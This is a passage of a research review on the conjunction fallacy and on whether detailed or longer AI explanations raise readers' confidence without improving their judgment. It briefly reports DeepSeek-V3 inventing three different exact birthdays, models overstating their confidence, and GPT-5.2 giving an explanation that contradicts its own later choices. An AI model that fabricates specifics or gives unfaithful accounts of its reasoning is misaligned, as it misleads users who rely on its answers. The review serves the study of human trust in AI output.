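*Source reliability and the conjunction fallacy* (Jarvstad and Hahn, 2011) reports three further experiments. Extra statements again did not have the predicted effect, and people did not commit the fallacy more often when the statements came from reliable sources. People did judge a source's reliability by how likely its statements were, much as they should under the model, but this inference does not seem to cause the conjunction fallacy.

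Tentori's review, *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?*, also uses the violinist experiment against the model. A violinist almost certainly owns an umbrella, so someone who mentions that detail should gain more credibility than someone who mentions music lessons. If credibility caused the error, people should have made it more often with the umbrella, but they made it more often with music lessons.

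### Witnesses who remember details

In *Degree of Detail of Eyewitness Testimony and Mock Juror Judgments*, Bell and Loftus (1988) had people act as jurors in a civil case about a car accident involving a pedestrian. The two sides gave conflicting accounts. The relative detail of their testimony affected how credible the jurors found the witnesses and how much of the negligence they assigned to each party.

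Detail does not consistently increase belief. *Psychology and Society*'s "Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?" describes four 1994 studies by Bell and Jones in which minor details had no significant effect on judgments of honesty.

Whether the jurors were reasonable depends on the likelihood ratio, and some details may be evidence against a witness's accuracy. Psychology and Society also cites a 1981 study by Wells and Leippe, in which witnesses who correctly identified the culprit remembered peripheral details less accurately than those who did not. Perhaps they had been looking at the culprit's face instead of the room. A juror who trusts an identification more because the witness also remembers the pictures on the wall may therefore have the relationship backward.

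### What detail signals when a model can write it

Detail can be a good sign of knowledge or effort when it is harder for some people to produce than for others. Economists call this *costly signaling*. Language models make detail easy for everyone to produce, which makes it weaker evidence of knowledge or effort.

If half of each group of strangers at the bus stop used a language model that always supplies an exact amount, the share of informed strangers who name one would rise from 80% to 90%, and the share of uninformed strangers who do so would rise from 20% to 60%. The ratio of the two shares would fall from 4 to 1.5, so an exact amount would raise the chance that a stranger is informed from 50% to only 60%. If all the strangers used the model, an exact amount would not raise that chance at all.

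*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found a similar pattern on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a short written proposal. The study covered about 61,000 coding jobs posted between 2021 and 2024. A language model scored each proposal from 0 to 18, mainly on how well it addressed the specific job. Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, freelancers who spent longer on a proposal tended to score higher. Among those who got the job, those with higher scores were also more likely to finish it with a five-star rating.

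Employers behaved as if they knew this. A score one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between proposals) improved a freelancer's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $25.67. Most prices were between $30 and $250.

In April 2023 the website introduced a tool that writes a proposal with one click. Proposals written with it scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. By the spring and summer of 2024, a score one standard deviation higher was worth only $14.85, and scores no longer predicted whether a freelancer would earn five stars. The time a freelancer had spent on the application still predicted this, but employers could not see how long that was.

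The proposals' scores varied more than before, but employers could no longer learn much about the freelancers from the differences. Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which written proposals carry no information. In that market, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often than in the market before ChatGPT.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same tool using over five million applications for programming and marketing jobs. They measured how closely each letter's wording matched the job post, and found that the correlation between a close match and a reply from the employer fell by 52% after the tool's launch. It fell even for letters written without the tool, presumably because employers could not tell which letters had been written with it. Freelancers who read the job post carefully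 and wrote a detailed letter themselves therefore got less credit for it.

The fall was larger among employers who had recently hired someone in the same field. Employers also began to rely more on freelancers' work histories, which are harder to fake but put newcomers at a disadvantage. Effort still seemed to help, since freelancers who spent longer editing the tool's drafts received more job offers.

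In science, one sign of quality, complex writing, may even have reversed. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 2.1 million preprints, papers posted online before peer review, and measured the complexity of their writing by the length of sentences and words. Complexity, like detail, can suggest that writers know their subject, though the two are different. Among papers from 2023 and 2024 that showed no sign of AI help, those with more complex writing were more likely to have reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but they were less likely to have done so among papers that showed signs of AI help. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference followed the same pattern.

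These results don't show that using a model made the papers worse. As Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge, researchers choose whether to use one, and those with weaker results may have used it more. Their software also detected AI use from abstracts alone and would have missed AI text that authors had heavily edited. The papers are from June 2024 or earlier, so they provide little evidence of how newer models have affected scientific writing.

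### Whether readers allow for AI writing

Employers on Freelancer.com learned to give less weight to a well-written proposal, but people reading ordinary messages may not. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) asked 647 people in the United States to imagine receiving an email and to judge its sender. They told one group that the sender had written the email alone, a second that AI had generated it, a third that either was possible, and a fourth nothing about AI.

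People who knew that AI had generated the message thought much less of the sender. Someone who doesn't know whether AI was used should form an opinion in between, depending on how likely AI use is. Instead, people who heard nothing about AI judged the sender almost exactly as if a human had written the entire message. Even those who learned that AI use was possible formed impressions that Zhu and Molnar consider too positive. Yet 46% of the participants said they had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks.

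The participants were judging senders, so the study does not show directly that readers believe too much of what AI-written messages say. It does suggest that readers don't allow for AI writing unless they have a reason to think about it. Employers on Freelancer.com had such a reason, because after ChatGPT's release they received an average of 63 applications per job, and those who hired someone found out how good the work was. A person who reads a single email usually gets no such feedback.

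People who use a chatbot know that a model wrote the text, but they still have to decide how much to trust its detail. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different exact birthdays for the same man, even though it lacked the correct information.

A model can be very accurate and still give details that don help a reader tell its well-grounded answers from its guesses. Suppose a model has good grounds for its answers to 90% of questions and guesses the rest, and it gives precise details 95% of the time in both cases. A reader should be 90% confident that any given answer is well grounded, but seeing the details should not change her confidence, because they are just as common in guesses.

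## The view that the question creates the error

An answer to the Linda problem is a mistake only if the person understood the question as the experimenters meant it. The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig argue that people who chose the feminist bank teller were often giving a sensible answer to a different question, and that clearer wording removes much of the error. If so, the Linda problem is poor evidence that readers believe detailed text more than they should.

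### Hearing "bank teller" as "not a feminist"

If a waiter offers "coffee or coffee with milk", the first option means black coffee. A person who reads "Linda is a bank teller" next to "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" may also take the first statement to mean that she isn't a feminist. Suppose again that Linda has a 10% chance of being a bank teller and, whatever her job, an 80% chance of being a feminist. She has an 8% chance of being a feminist bank teller and only a 2% chance of being a bank teller who isn't a feminist, so the popular answer is right on that reading.

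Tversky and Kahneman knew of this problem. In an earlier study, most people said that a description was more likely to fit a physical education teacher than a teacher, and they accepted that "teacher" might have seemed to exclude physical education. For Linda, they asked 119 students to rate each statement from 1 to 9 instead of choosing between them, since it makes sense to rate two statements even when one includes the other. Of these students, 82% still gave the feminist bank teller the higher rating. Tversky and Kahneman then added "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" to the shorter statement, and 57% of another 75 students made the error.

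The fall from 82% to 57% suggests that some people had taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist". But the new wording also mentions feminism, which seems to have made the statement more attractive. Separate groups each rated one version after rating an unrelated statement about Linda, and the averages were 3.3 for the plain bank teller, 3.9 for the "whether or not" version and 4.5 for the feminist bank teller. These ratings are also the best evidence that the "not a feminist" reading can't explain everything, because the people who rated the plain statement had not seen the feminist one and so had no reason to treat the two as alternatives.

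### Hearing "probable" as "plausible"

In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) point out that dictionaries and thesauruses connect "probable" with "credible" and "plausible" as well as with mathematical chance. They argue that people choose between these meanings using a principle described by the philosopher Paul Grice, that listeners expect whatever a speaker tells them to be relevant. The conjunction rule gives the answer to the Linda problem without the description of Linda, so participants who assume that the description matters will look for a meaning of "probable" that makes it matter, such as "plausible, given what we know about her".

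Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, and 15 broke the conjunction rule. They then asked all 18 to explain "probability" to an imaginary participant who spoke little German. Only 7 of the students' 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 who broke the rule gave no mathematical paraphrase.

The sample was small, and the students explained the word only after they had used it. A student who tried to judge mathematical probability by asking how well the statement fitted Linda might also describe the task as judging plausibility. The paraphrases therefore cannot show whether the students misunderstood the question or understood it and answered an easier one. However, Hertwig and Gigerenzer report that more people followed the rule in contexts designed to suggest a mathematical meaning.

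Another way to test the argument is to remove the word "probable". Tversky and Kahneman asked 60 students which statement about Linda they would bet on if they could win $10. A bet is won only if the statement is true, however plausible it sounds, but 56% chose the feminist bank teller. That is still a majority, though well below the 85% who had called her more probable.

The options in the dice game described earlier, in which a player bets on a sequence of colors, do not include the words "probable" or "and". Of the 125 students who played for a real $25, 65% chose the longer sequence, which is the worse bet, as did 62% of those who made an imaginary bet. Tversky and Kahneman's interviews suggest that few players noticed that one sequence contained the other. When the researchers showed another 88 students an argument for each choice, 76% picked the correct argument, so most could follow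 the logic once someone had pointed it out. A similar argument about Linda persuaded only 35%.

Paying people for correct answers reduces the error a little. Yechiam and Zeif (2023), in *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments*, combined experiments with 3,276 participants and found that, on average, 45% answered correctly when they were not paid for a right answer and 55% did when they were. The size of the payment made no detectable difference. Some people evidently answer carelessly when nothing is at stake, but nearly half still get it wrong when a right answer would earn them money.

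### Whether a single event has a probability

In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, Gigerenzer (1991) raises a more basic objection. Many statisticians are frequentists, who define probability as how often something happens in a long series of cases. Richard von Mises, a founder of this school, thought probability theory did not apply to the question of whether Germany would some day fight a war with Liberia. The question about Linda also concerns a single case, so on a strict frequentist view, no judgment about her can violate the laws of probability.

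Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, traces the argument through both sides' articles from the 1990s. Kahneman and Tversky replied that a person is less likely to die within a week than within a year, whether or not either chance has an exact value, and that most people would consider the opposite claim a mistake. Gigerenzer answered that if the person is already close to death, a sensible listener may think the question is about this week versus the rest of the year. He may be right, but this is another point about wording and doesn't show that single events lack probabilities. Even a strict frequentist can see that a bet on "bank teller" pays whenever a bet on "feminist bank teller" does.

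The objection matters more for calibration. In one of the experiments Gigerenzer describes, 80 people were overconfident about single answers but accurate about how many they had got right overall. They answered questions such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. Their average confidence in each answer was 67%, but only 52% of the answers were right. After every 50 questions, they also estimated how many they had got right. These estimates averaged 52%, and the true figure was 53%.

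Gigerenzer concludes that the gap between confidence and accuracy is not an error in probability. The gap can still do harm. Kahneman and Tversky give the example of a surgeon who tells patients she is 99% confident of a complete recovery but is right only 75% of the time when she says this.

### Counting people instead of estimating percentages

If questions about single cases confuse people, questions about groups should lead to fewer errors. Tversky and Kahneman described a health survey of men in British Columbia and asked participants what percentage of the men had had a heart attack, and what percentage both were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Participants who gave a higher answer to the second question made the error. Other groups of participants answered slightly different versions.

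| Form of the question | Participants | Share who made the error |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 147 | 65% |
| Percentages, with the share of men over 55 estimated first | 159 | 31% |
| Counts out of 100 men | 117 | 25% |
| Counts, with the number of men over 55 estimated first | 360 | 11% |

Counts make it easier to see that one group lies inside another. Someone who imagines 100 men and decides that 20 have had heart attacks must then look for the older men among those 20, and so cannot count more than 20. With percentages, people can more easily rely on a general impression that age and heart attacks go together.

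Another explanation, from Hertwig and Gigerenzer, is that asking for a frequency leaves less room for non-mathematical meanings. This may be true of the Linda problem, but it doesn't fit the health survey. The percentage version already asked about a group of real men and did not use the word "probable", yet it produced the most errors. Asking people to first estimate the share of men over 55 halved the errors, even though the wording of the other two questions stayed the same.

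The participants also had not mistaken the question for one about how common heart attacks are among men over 55. When Tversky and Kahneman asked a new group that question, the average answer was 59%. In the original version, those who made the error gave an average of 45% for men who were both over 55 and had had a heart attack.

Asking for counts helps people much less when they see only one of the two descriptions. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and another group how many seven-letter words with "n" as the second-to-last letter. Every word of the first type is also of the second type, but the median estimates were 13.4 for the first and 4.7 for the second. Words ending in "ing" come to mind more easily. The questions asked for counts and contained no ambiguous "and" or "probable".

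Collins recounts that Kahneman and Tversky found something similar for Linda in 1996. They asked students to imagine 1,000 women who fitted her description. Of the 36 students who estimated both the number of bank tellers and the number who were also active feminists, 64% followed the conjunction rule. When separate groups estimated the two numbers, the estimates for feminist bank tellers were significantly higher than those for bank tellers.

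Gigerenzer objected that nobody in the separate groups had contradicted himself. Kahneman and Tversky replied that, by the same reasoning, a trial could never show that one drug works better than another, because no patient takes both. Their reply is convincing because the two groups' estimates cannot both be accurate, just as the Istanbul forecasters' estimates could not.

### The dispute over "and"

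Hertwig had a different objection to the 1996 experiment, which was that "and" can cover everyone in either group. "We invited friends and colleagues" means that everyone who was a friend or a colleague was invited. If people read "bank tellers and active feminists" the same way, it covers every woman who is one or the other, so the number should be higher than the number of bank tellers.

Tversky and Kahneman had tested a version of this objection in 1983, using the forecast that Borg would lose the first set but win the match. They showed 56 students possible set-by-set results and asked which ones fitted each forecast. For that forecast, almost all the students accepted only results in which Borg did both. For "Borg will lose the first set", they also accepted results in which he lost the match, so they had not read the forecast as excluding or requiring a win. However, "lose the first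 set but win the match" is less ambiguous than "bank tellers and active feminists".

In an unpublished experiment in Munich, Hertwig asked three groups of 30 students how many of 1,000 women like Linda fit a description. The average estimates were 132 for bank tellers, 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists" and 125 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". The combined description got a higher estimate than bank tellers only when it was worded with "and". Of the students who saw that version, 30% asked the experimenter which meaning it had.

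Hertwig and Kahneman then ran experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports the results. They used the phrase "bank tellers and are feminists", which is hard to read as "bank tellers or feminists". Hertwig predicted that this wording would remove the effect, and Kahneman predicted that it would not. Each participant estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one of the descriptions. In two of the three experiments, participants also judged other descriptions, such as "high school teachers".

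Twenty years later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues registered their plans in advance and repeated the test online with 1,032 people (*Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, 2021). The table gives the average estimates for Linda.

| Experiment | Other descriptions | Bank tellers | "Bank tellers and feminists" | "Bank tellers and are feminists" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
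| Mellers and colleagues, first | One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Mellers and colleagues, second | None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Mellers and colleagues, third | Five | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues | None | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

In 2001, Kahneman's prediction held in the first and third experiments, and Hertwig's held in the second. Both men concluded that the other descriptions had encouraged people to compare. In the first experiment, about two-thirds of participants gave numbers that added up to 100, as if every woman had to be either a high school teacher or whatever else they were asked about. Hertwig accepted that the ambiguity of "and" was only one cause of the effect. Kahneman accepted that people sometimes override their sense of resemblance, and suggested that they read more carefully when they judge only one description.

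The 2021 results count against both men's accounts of the second experiment. Chandrashekar and colleagues also used no other descriptions, but they found the effect with both phrases, and they had more than twice as many people in each group. On average, people thought that 58 of 100 women like Linda were feminists, so anyone who read "and" as "or" should have answered at least 58. If about a fifth of participants had read it that way, that alone could have raised the average answer from 10 to 19. But the wording "and are" should then have brought the average back down, and it did not.

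Hertwig, Benz and Krauss (2008) restated the argument about "and" in *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and*, and Tentori and Crupi (2011), in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*, questioned whether it was tenable.

The effect does not always appear. Both teams also described James, a rebellious college dropout from a family of artists, and asked about "Republicans", "artists" and "Republicans and artists". In 2021 the average estimate was 18 for Republicans and 15 for Republicans who were also artists, so there was no sign of the error. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that James's description fitted an artist less well than Linda's fitted a feminist, since people thought only 36 of 100 men like him were artists.

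The 2001 results for James point the same way. The effect appeared in the two experiments where the average for artists was 25 and 34 points above the average for Republicans. It did not appear in the experiment where the gap was 12 points, or in 2021, when the gap was 18 points. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because a low estimate for Republicans both widens the gap and makes the error easier to find.

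### Errors when the odds are given

People also make the error in games where they know the odds. In *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, Marshall and Meins (2026) asked three groups of psychology students about a game with poker chips. In one version, a single player has to draw a green chip from a bag of 30 green and 90 yellow. The opposing team has two players, and both must draw green. One draws from a bag with the same mix as the single player's, and the other from a bag of 90 green and 30 yellow. In any round, the single player has a 25% chance of success and the team 19%. Yet 60%, 55% and 72% of the students in the three groups rated the team's chance of winning higher.

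When all three players had an equally poor mix, only 31% to 43% made the error. Adding a player who was likely to succeed apparently made the team look stronger, even though the team still needed both players to succeed. The comparison is imperfect because the team's real chance was also lower when the mixes were equally poor, at 6%. Since 25% and 19% are close, careless estimates would also produce many errors. The error rate was significantly above one half only in the third group.

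The students also judged statements about Linda. In the second group, 19% made the error when they knew only her name, and 45% did after reading her description. The statements were the same in both cases, so an ambiguous "and" cannot explain the increase. Hertwig and Gigerenzer's argument about relevance can explain it, because the description gives people a reason to think the question is about plausibility. But only 19% made the error without the description, so the wording alone does not lead most people to make it.

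Marshall and Meins found a similar change in 10- and 11-year-olds, who made more errors after hearing a story about a character's day, but not in 4- and 5-year-olds. Perhaps children have to learn which traits usually go together before a description can mislead them, although they are also learning to work out what a questioner means.

When students in the third group thought aloud, they made fewer errors about people but not significantly fewer about poker chips. They always thought aloud after the silent version, and with new characters, so practice or easier stories may explain the improvement.

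The error rates on the Linda problem were 37%, 45% and 67% in the three groups, though all were psychology students at the same university. Marshall and Meins could not explain the variation, which is a reason to be cautious about comparing small groups, including the 60 students who considered betting on Linda.

### How much of the error wording explains

The "whether or not" version and the bet address different misunderstandings, but their error rates were almost the same, at 57% and 56%. The original versions had produced error rates of 82% and 85%, so each change removed about a third of the errors. Using both together might have removed more. But a bet may also help people notice that one statement includes the other, so some of the improvement may have come from better reasoning rather than a clearer question.

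Clearer language does not as easily explain the much larger improvement in the health survey. Those participants could understand the percentage question, but the counts and the extra estimate helped them see how its parts were related. The effect also appears in separate groups and in the dice game, where the ambiguities of the Linda problem do not arise.

These results matter most for AI outputs because a person who asks a chatbot about bus fares usually gets a single forecast, with no shorter version to compare it with. She may understand it fully and still not think to ask how likely a fare increase would be without the other details.

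## Do longer explanations raise confidence without improving judgment?

A chatbot that predicts a fare increase will usually give reasons too. Most of these are supporting details, which can justifiably raise a reader's confidence in the forecast. If detail is a fair sign of knowledge, a model's explanations should be more convincing when its answers are right, and so help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. If detail misleads, explanations will raise confidence in right and wrong answers alike. Researchers have tested this with questions whose answers they already knew.

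### Long, short and bare answers

The fullest test comes from Steyvers and colleagues, who studied 301 people in the United States. Some judged answers from GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 to multiple-choice exam questions in ten subjects. The questions came from MMLU, a standard test of language models that covers high school to professional level. Others judged GPT-4o mini's short answers to trivia questions. All three models are now several generations old.

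The researchers also measured each model's internal confidence. For an exam question, this was the probability the model gave to the letter it chose. For a trivia question, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". They then selected 350 exam questions for each model, and 336 trivia questions, to cover low and high confidence about equally. GPT-3.5 answered 55% of its questions correctly, PaLM 2 50% and GPT-4o mini 63%.

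Each person saw 40 questions with the model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was correct, without seeing the model's internal confidence. To begin with, 122 people read explanations that the models had written in their usual style. On the exam questions, these readers tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. They could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, with discrimination scores of 0.59 or 0.60 for all three models, where guessing gives 0.5. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so it contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but little of it reached the readers.

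The choice of questions may account for some of the overestimate. A set that covers low and high model confidence equally is probably harder than a typical set, so a reader who knew roughly how accurate GPT-3.5 usually is would look overconfident here. But that doesn't explain why readers' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so much less well than the models' own confidence did on the same questions.

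Another 179 people read explanations that differed in stated certainty and length. Each began with a statement that the model was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure" of its answer, followed by nothing more, a brief reason, or a full explanation. Typical lengths were 9 words for the bare statement, 24 to 34 for the brief reason and 64 to 115 for the full explanation, depending on the model. Each question appeared about equally often in all nine versions, so the answers were about equally accurate at every length.

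Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident after a brief reason than after a bare statement, and more confident still after a full explanation. The Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the results are if there is a difference than if there is none, was over 100 for the first increase and 25 for the second. Discrimination did not improve, averaging 0.57 with bare statements and 0.54 with full explanations. The Bayes factor for that comparison was 0.23, so the results were about four times more probable if length made no difference than if it did.

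The longer text did not help readers decide which answers to believe, so their extra confidence was undeserved, even if it corrected some readers' excessive doubt.

One of the physics questions suggests why. It is about what two carts have in common immediately after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 gave the correct answer, velocity. Its brief "sure" explanation was that velocity is conserved in collisions, which is false. Its full "sure" explanation gave the correct reason, that carts stuck together must move together. A reader who doesn't know physics can't tell which explanation is sound, only which is longer. Even people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject were not significantly better at judging GPT-3.5's answers in it.

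Stated certainty also strongly affected confidence, and this could be useful. When Steyvers and colleagues looked separately at judgments in which the model's wording happened to match its internal confidence, readers had better calibration and discrimination than people who read the usual explanations. Their own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate, because most of them knew too little to correct the model. Across the exam experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

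### Overconfidence without an explanation

Seeing a model's answer can make people overconfident, even without an explanation. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) asked people yes-or-no questions, generated by an algorithm to make them unlikely to appear in models' training data. People working alone got 66% right and were 70% confident on average. In another experiment, people answered, saw the answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, and could then revise their own.

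Participants' accuracy rose by 5.6 to 7 percentage points, but their confidence rose by more. Among people who saw only the model's answer, overconfidence grew by 4.2 points, so their confidence must have risen by about 10 to 11 points. Better accuracy justified more than half of that rise. People who had been unsure of their own answers had the largest increases in both accuracy and overconfidence.

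Some participants also saw how confident the model said it was. This did not significantly improve their accuracy, but their overconfidence grew by 7.6 points instead of 4.2. All five models that Sun and colleagues tested had overestimated their own accuracy. That probably explains why stated confidence did harm here, while wording that matched the model's internal confidence helped in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues.

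### Catching wrong answers

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared explained answers with bare ones. They recruited 125 people with a high school education and showed them problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that most could follow but not solve. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and earned a small bonus for each correct judgment.

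| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Answer and a summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people judged 53.8% of answers correctly with no explanation and 56.2% to 60.4% with one. People who read the model's full reasoning accepted many more right answers than people who saw the answer alone, and no more wrong ones. A one-sided argument for the answer made people accept more right and wrong answers, but the increase was larger for right ones. These results are more favorable to explanations than the paper's conclusion that the model's reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people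 without informing them.

These differences may be due to chance, since each group had only 25 people and made about 200 judgments. The study is therefore weak evidence on whether explanations help. A fifth group, which saw arguments for and against each answer, accepted the fewest wrong answers. Palod and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones.

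People were poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. When they rated the full reasoning as helpful, they accepted 87% of answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% accepted and 67% judged correctly when they rated it as unhelpful. Some of the unhelpful reasoning may have been bad enough to reveal that the answer was wrong.

Explanations look worse when compared with the evidence itself. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 70% of the facts were correct. One group could read the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an explanation by a language model.

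The group with explanations accepted 86.5% of the facts, compared with 71.5% for the group with the article and 64.7% for the group with paragraphs. These rates and each group's overall accuracy imply that the group with explanations accepted about 60% of the false facts, compared with about 26% for the article group and 19% for the paragraph group. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, because people who accept nearly everything are also right about nearly all the true facts.

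In the study by Irons and colleagues, people who saw explanations were as sure of their judgments as those who didn't, with group averages of 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5, but they missed more than twice as many errors. The study would have found no effect if it had measured only confidence.

Much of their trust was reasonable given what they knew. The instructions said that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct. In fact, the researchers had asked that AI to justify the answer, although it sometimes objected to a false one anyway. Believing that a second system has checked an answer is a better reason to accept it than the length or detail of the explanation. The explanations were also faster to use, with people taking about 25 seconds per correct judgment, compared with 46 when they used the article.

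### Predicting what a model will answer

An explanation might teach people how a model reaches its answers, even if it doesn't help them decide whether an answer is true. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested this with 28 volunteers. They saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one. They then read GPT-4's explanation of the original answer and predicted again.

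Participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5 when they were given the explanation, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is only about 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. The rise in confidence is much larger, but everyone predicted first without the explanation and then with it, so a second look at the same question may have made them surer. Confidence was also rated out of 5, not as a probability, so the ratings cannot show how far it exceeded accuracy.

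The volunteers' comments show how explanations helped and how they misled. People did well when an explanation included a rule that also applied to the new question. For example, a reader learned from one explanation that a national program provides free or cheap lunches to eligible students, and used this to predict GPT-4's answer about whether few students are guaranteed a school lunch. In other cases, a plausible but irrelevant detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. In Hong and Roth's example, a reader inferred what GPT-4 would say about police officers from an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs.

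Explanations helped much more when language models did the predicting. The average gain was about 15 points for a strong model and 30 for a weak one, though these gains may be inflated because the models could decline to guess. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) found smaller but consistent gains with newer systems, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models to make decisions such as whether a patient had heart disease. Five other models then predicted what each would decide in a similar case. Reading the first model's explanation raised their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points.

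A model's own explanations helped predictors more than explanations by other models that had reached the same decision, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about how it decides. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it had the car swerve into the men, despite that principle.

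These results partly support the view that trusting detail can be reasonable. However, Mayne and colleagues tested whether other models, rather than people, could use the information. An accurate account of how a model reached an answer may also increase a reader's confidence in that answer even if that answer is wrong.

### Separating length from what comes with it

A longer answer usually gives more particular facts, names and figures (specificity), and it may also be easier to read (fluency) or sound more certain. Any of these could raise readers' confidence in it.

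Steyvers and colleagues varied stated certainty separately from length, but their longer explanations also gave more reasons, so the study did not isolate the effect of length. They cite research on peer review in which people found longer reviews more persuasive and informative than shorter ones with the same information. This research comes closer to isolating length, but it did not test AI answers.

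In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), Friedman, Wang and colleagues asked 24 professionals to evaluate 15 answers that GPT-5 wrote to critical thinking questions. The researchers had planted a false conclusion in seven of the answers. People caught an estimated 54% of the errors in medium-length answers, compared with 25% in short answers and 31% in long ones. However, each question came with an answer of only one length, so each length had only about two or three planted errors. One or two obvious errors could have produced the whole pattern.

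*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found that neither the length nor the readability of a chatbot's answers predicted how much it persuaded people. About 400 people talked to the chatbot, which sometimes referred to their background. Doing so made its answers about 21 words longer and easier to read. That difference in length was small, so much longer answers might still have an effect.

The clearest test of specificity is *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025). It showed 304 people AI answers with either one fact and one citation, or at least two facts, two citations and two statistics. Each answer had a doubtful, neutral or very confident tone. Detailed answers in a neutral tone changed beliefs the most. A very confident tone also moved beliefs toward the AI's position, but it was less likely to make people change sides.

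On factual questions, people judged 63.3% of claims correctly before seeing the AI's answer and 80.0% afterward. The AI was always right on these questions, so detail that persuaded people could only make their judgments more accurate. The experiment shows that specific answers can change beliefs more than vague ones, but not whether people would have resisted specific answers that were wrong.

Evidence about fluency is harder to find. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), AI models repeatedly rewrote scientific texts, each working from another's version. Readers rated the final versions as more credible than the originals, whether the original was cautious or assertive, even though the underlying evidence had not changed. But the rewriting also made cautious language more assertive, so it's unclear how much of the effect came from smoother prose.

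| Study | What the design isolates | What changes along with length or style |
|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | Stated certainty | Longer explanations also give more reasons |
| Sun and colleagues | Stated certainty, as a percentage | Nothing, since there are no explanations |
| Wu and colleagues | Specificity and stated certainty | More specific answers are probably longer |
| Friedman and colleagues | None of the four | The question changes with length |
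| *Personalized to Persuade* | None of the four | Longer answers also refer to the user's background |
| *Lost Before Translation* | None of the four | Rewritten texts may be both smoother and more assertive |

None of these experiments lengthened an AI answer without adding information and then tested whether people could judge its accuracy. The evidence that fuller explanations raise confidence is stronger than the evidence that the number of words is the reason.

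### Why irrelevant detail can be convincing

In a 2008 experiment, Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, some with an added statement about the brain that was irrelevant to the explanation's logic. People without expertise in neuroscience found the explanations more satisfying with the added statement, especially when the explanations were bad. Experts did not share this preference. Most people who read a model's explanation of an exam answer are like the non-experts, because they cannot tell which parts of it matter.

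Christos Bechlivanidis and colleagues reported in 2017 that people preferred explanations with concrete details to more abstract ones, and often did not mark an explanation down for including details that made no difference to the outcome. But people did mark down a concrete explanation if it left out the properties that caused the outcome. A reader might therefore prefer an explanation of a fare increase that included the date of the last board meeting, but not if it left out the budget shortfall that caused the increase.

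Participants in both studies rated how good an explanation was, not how likely its conclusion was to be true. Higher ratings could plausibly go with stronger belief, though, because people in Palod and colleagues' study accepted far more answers when they found the reasoning helpful.

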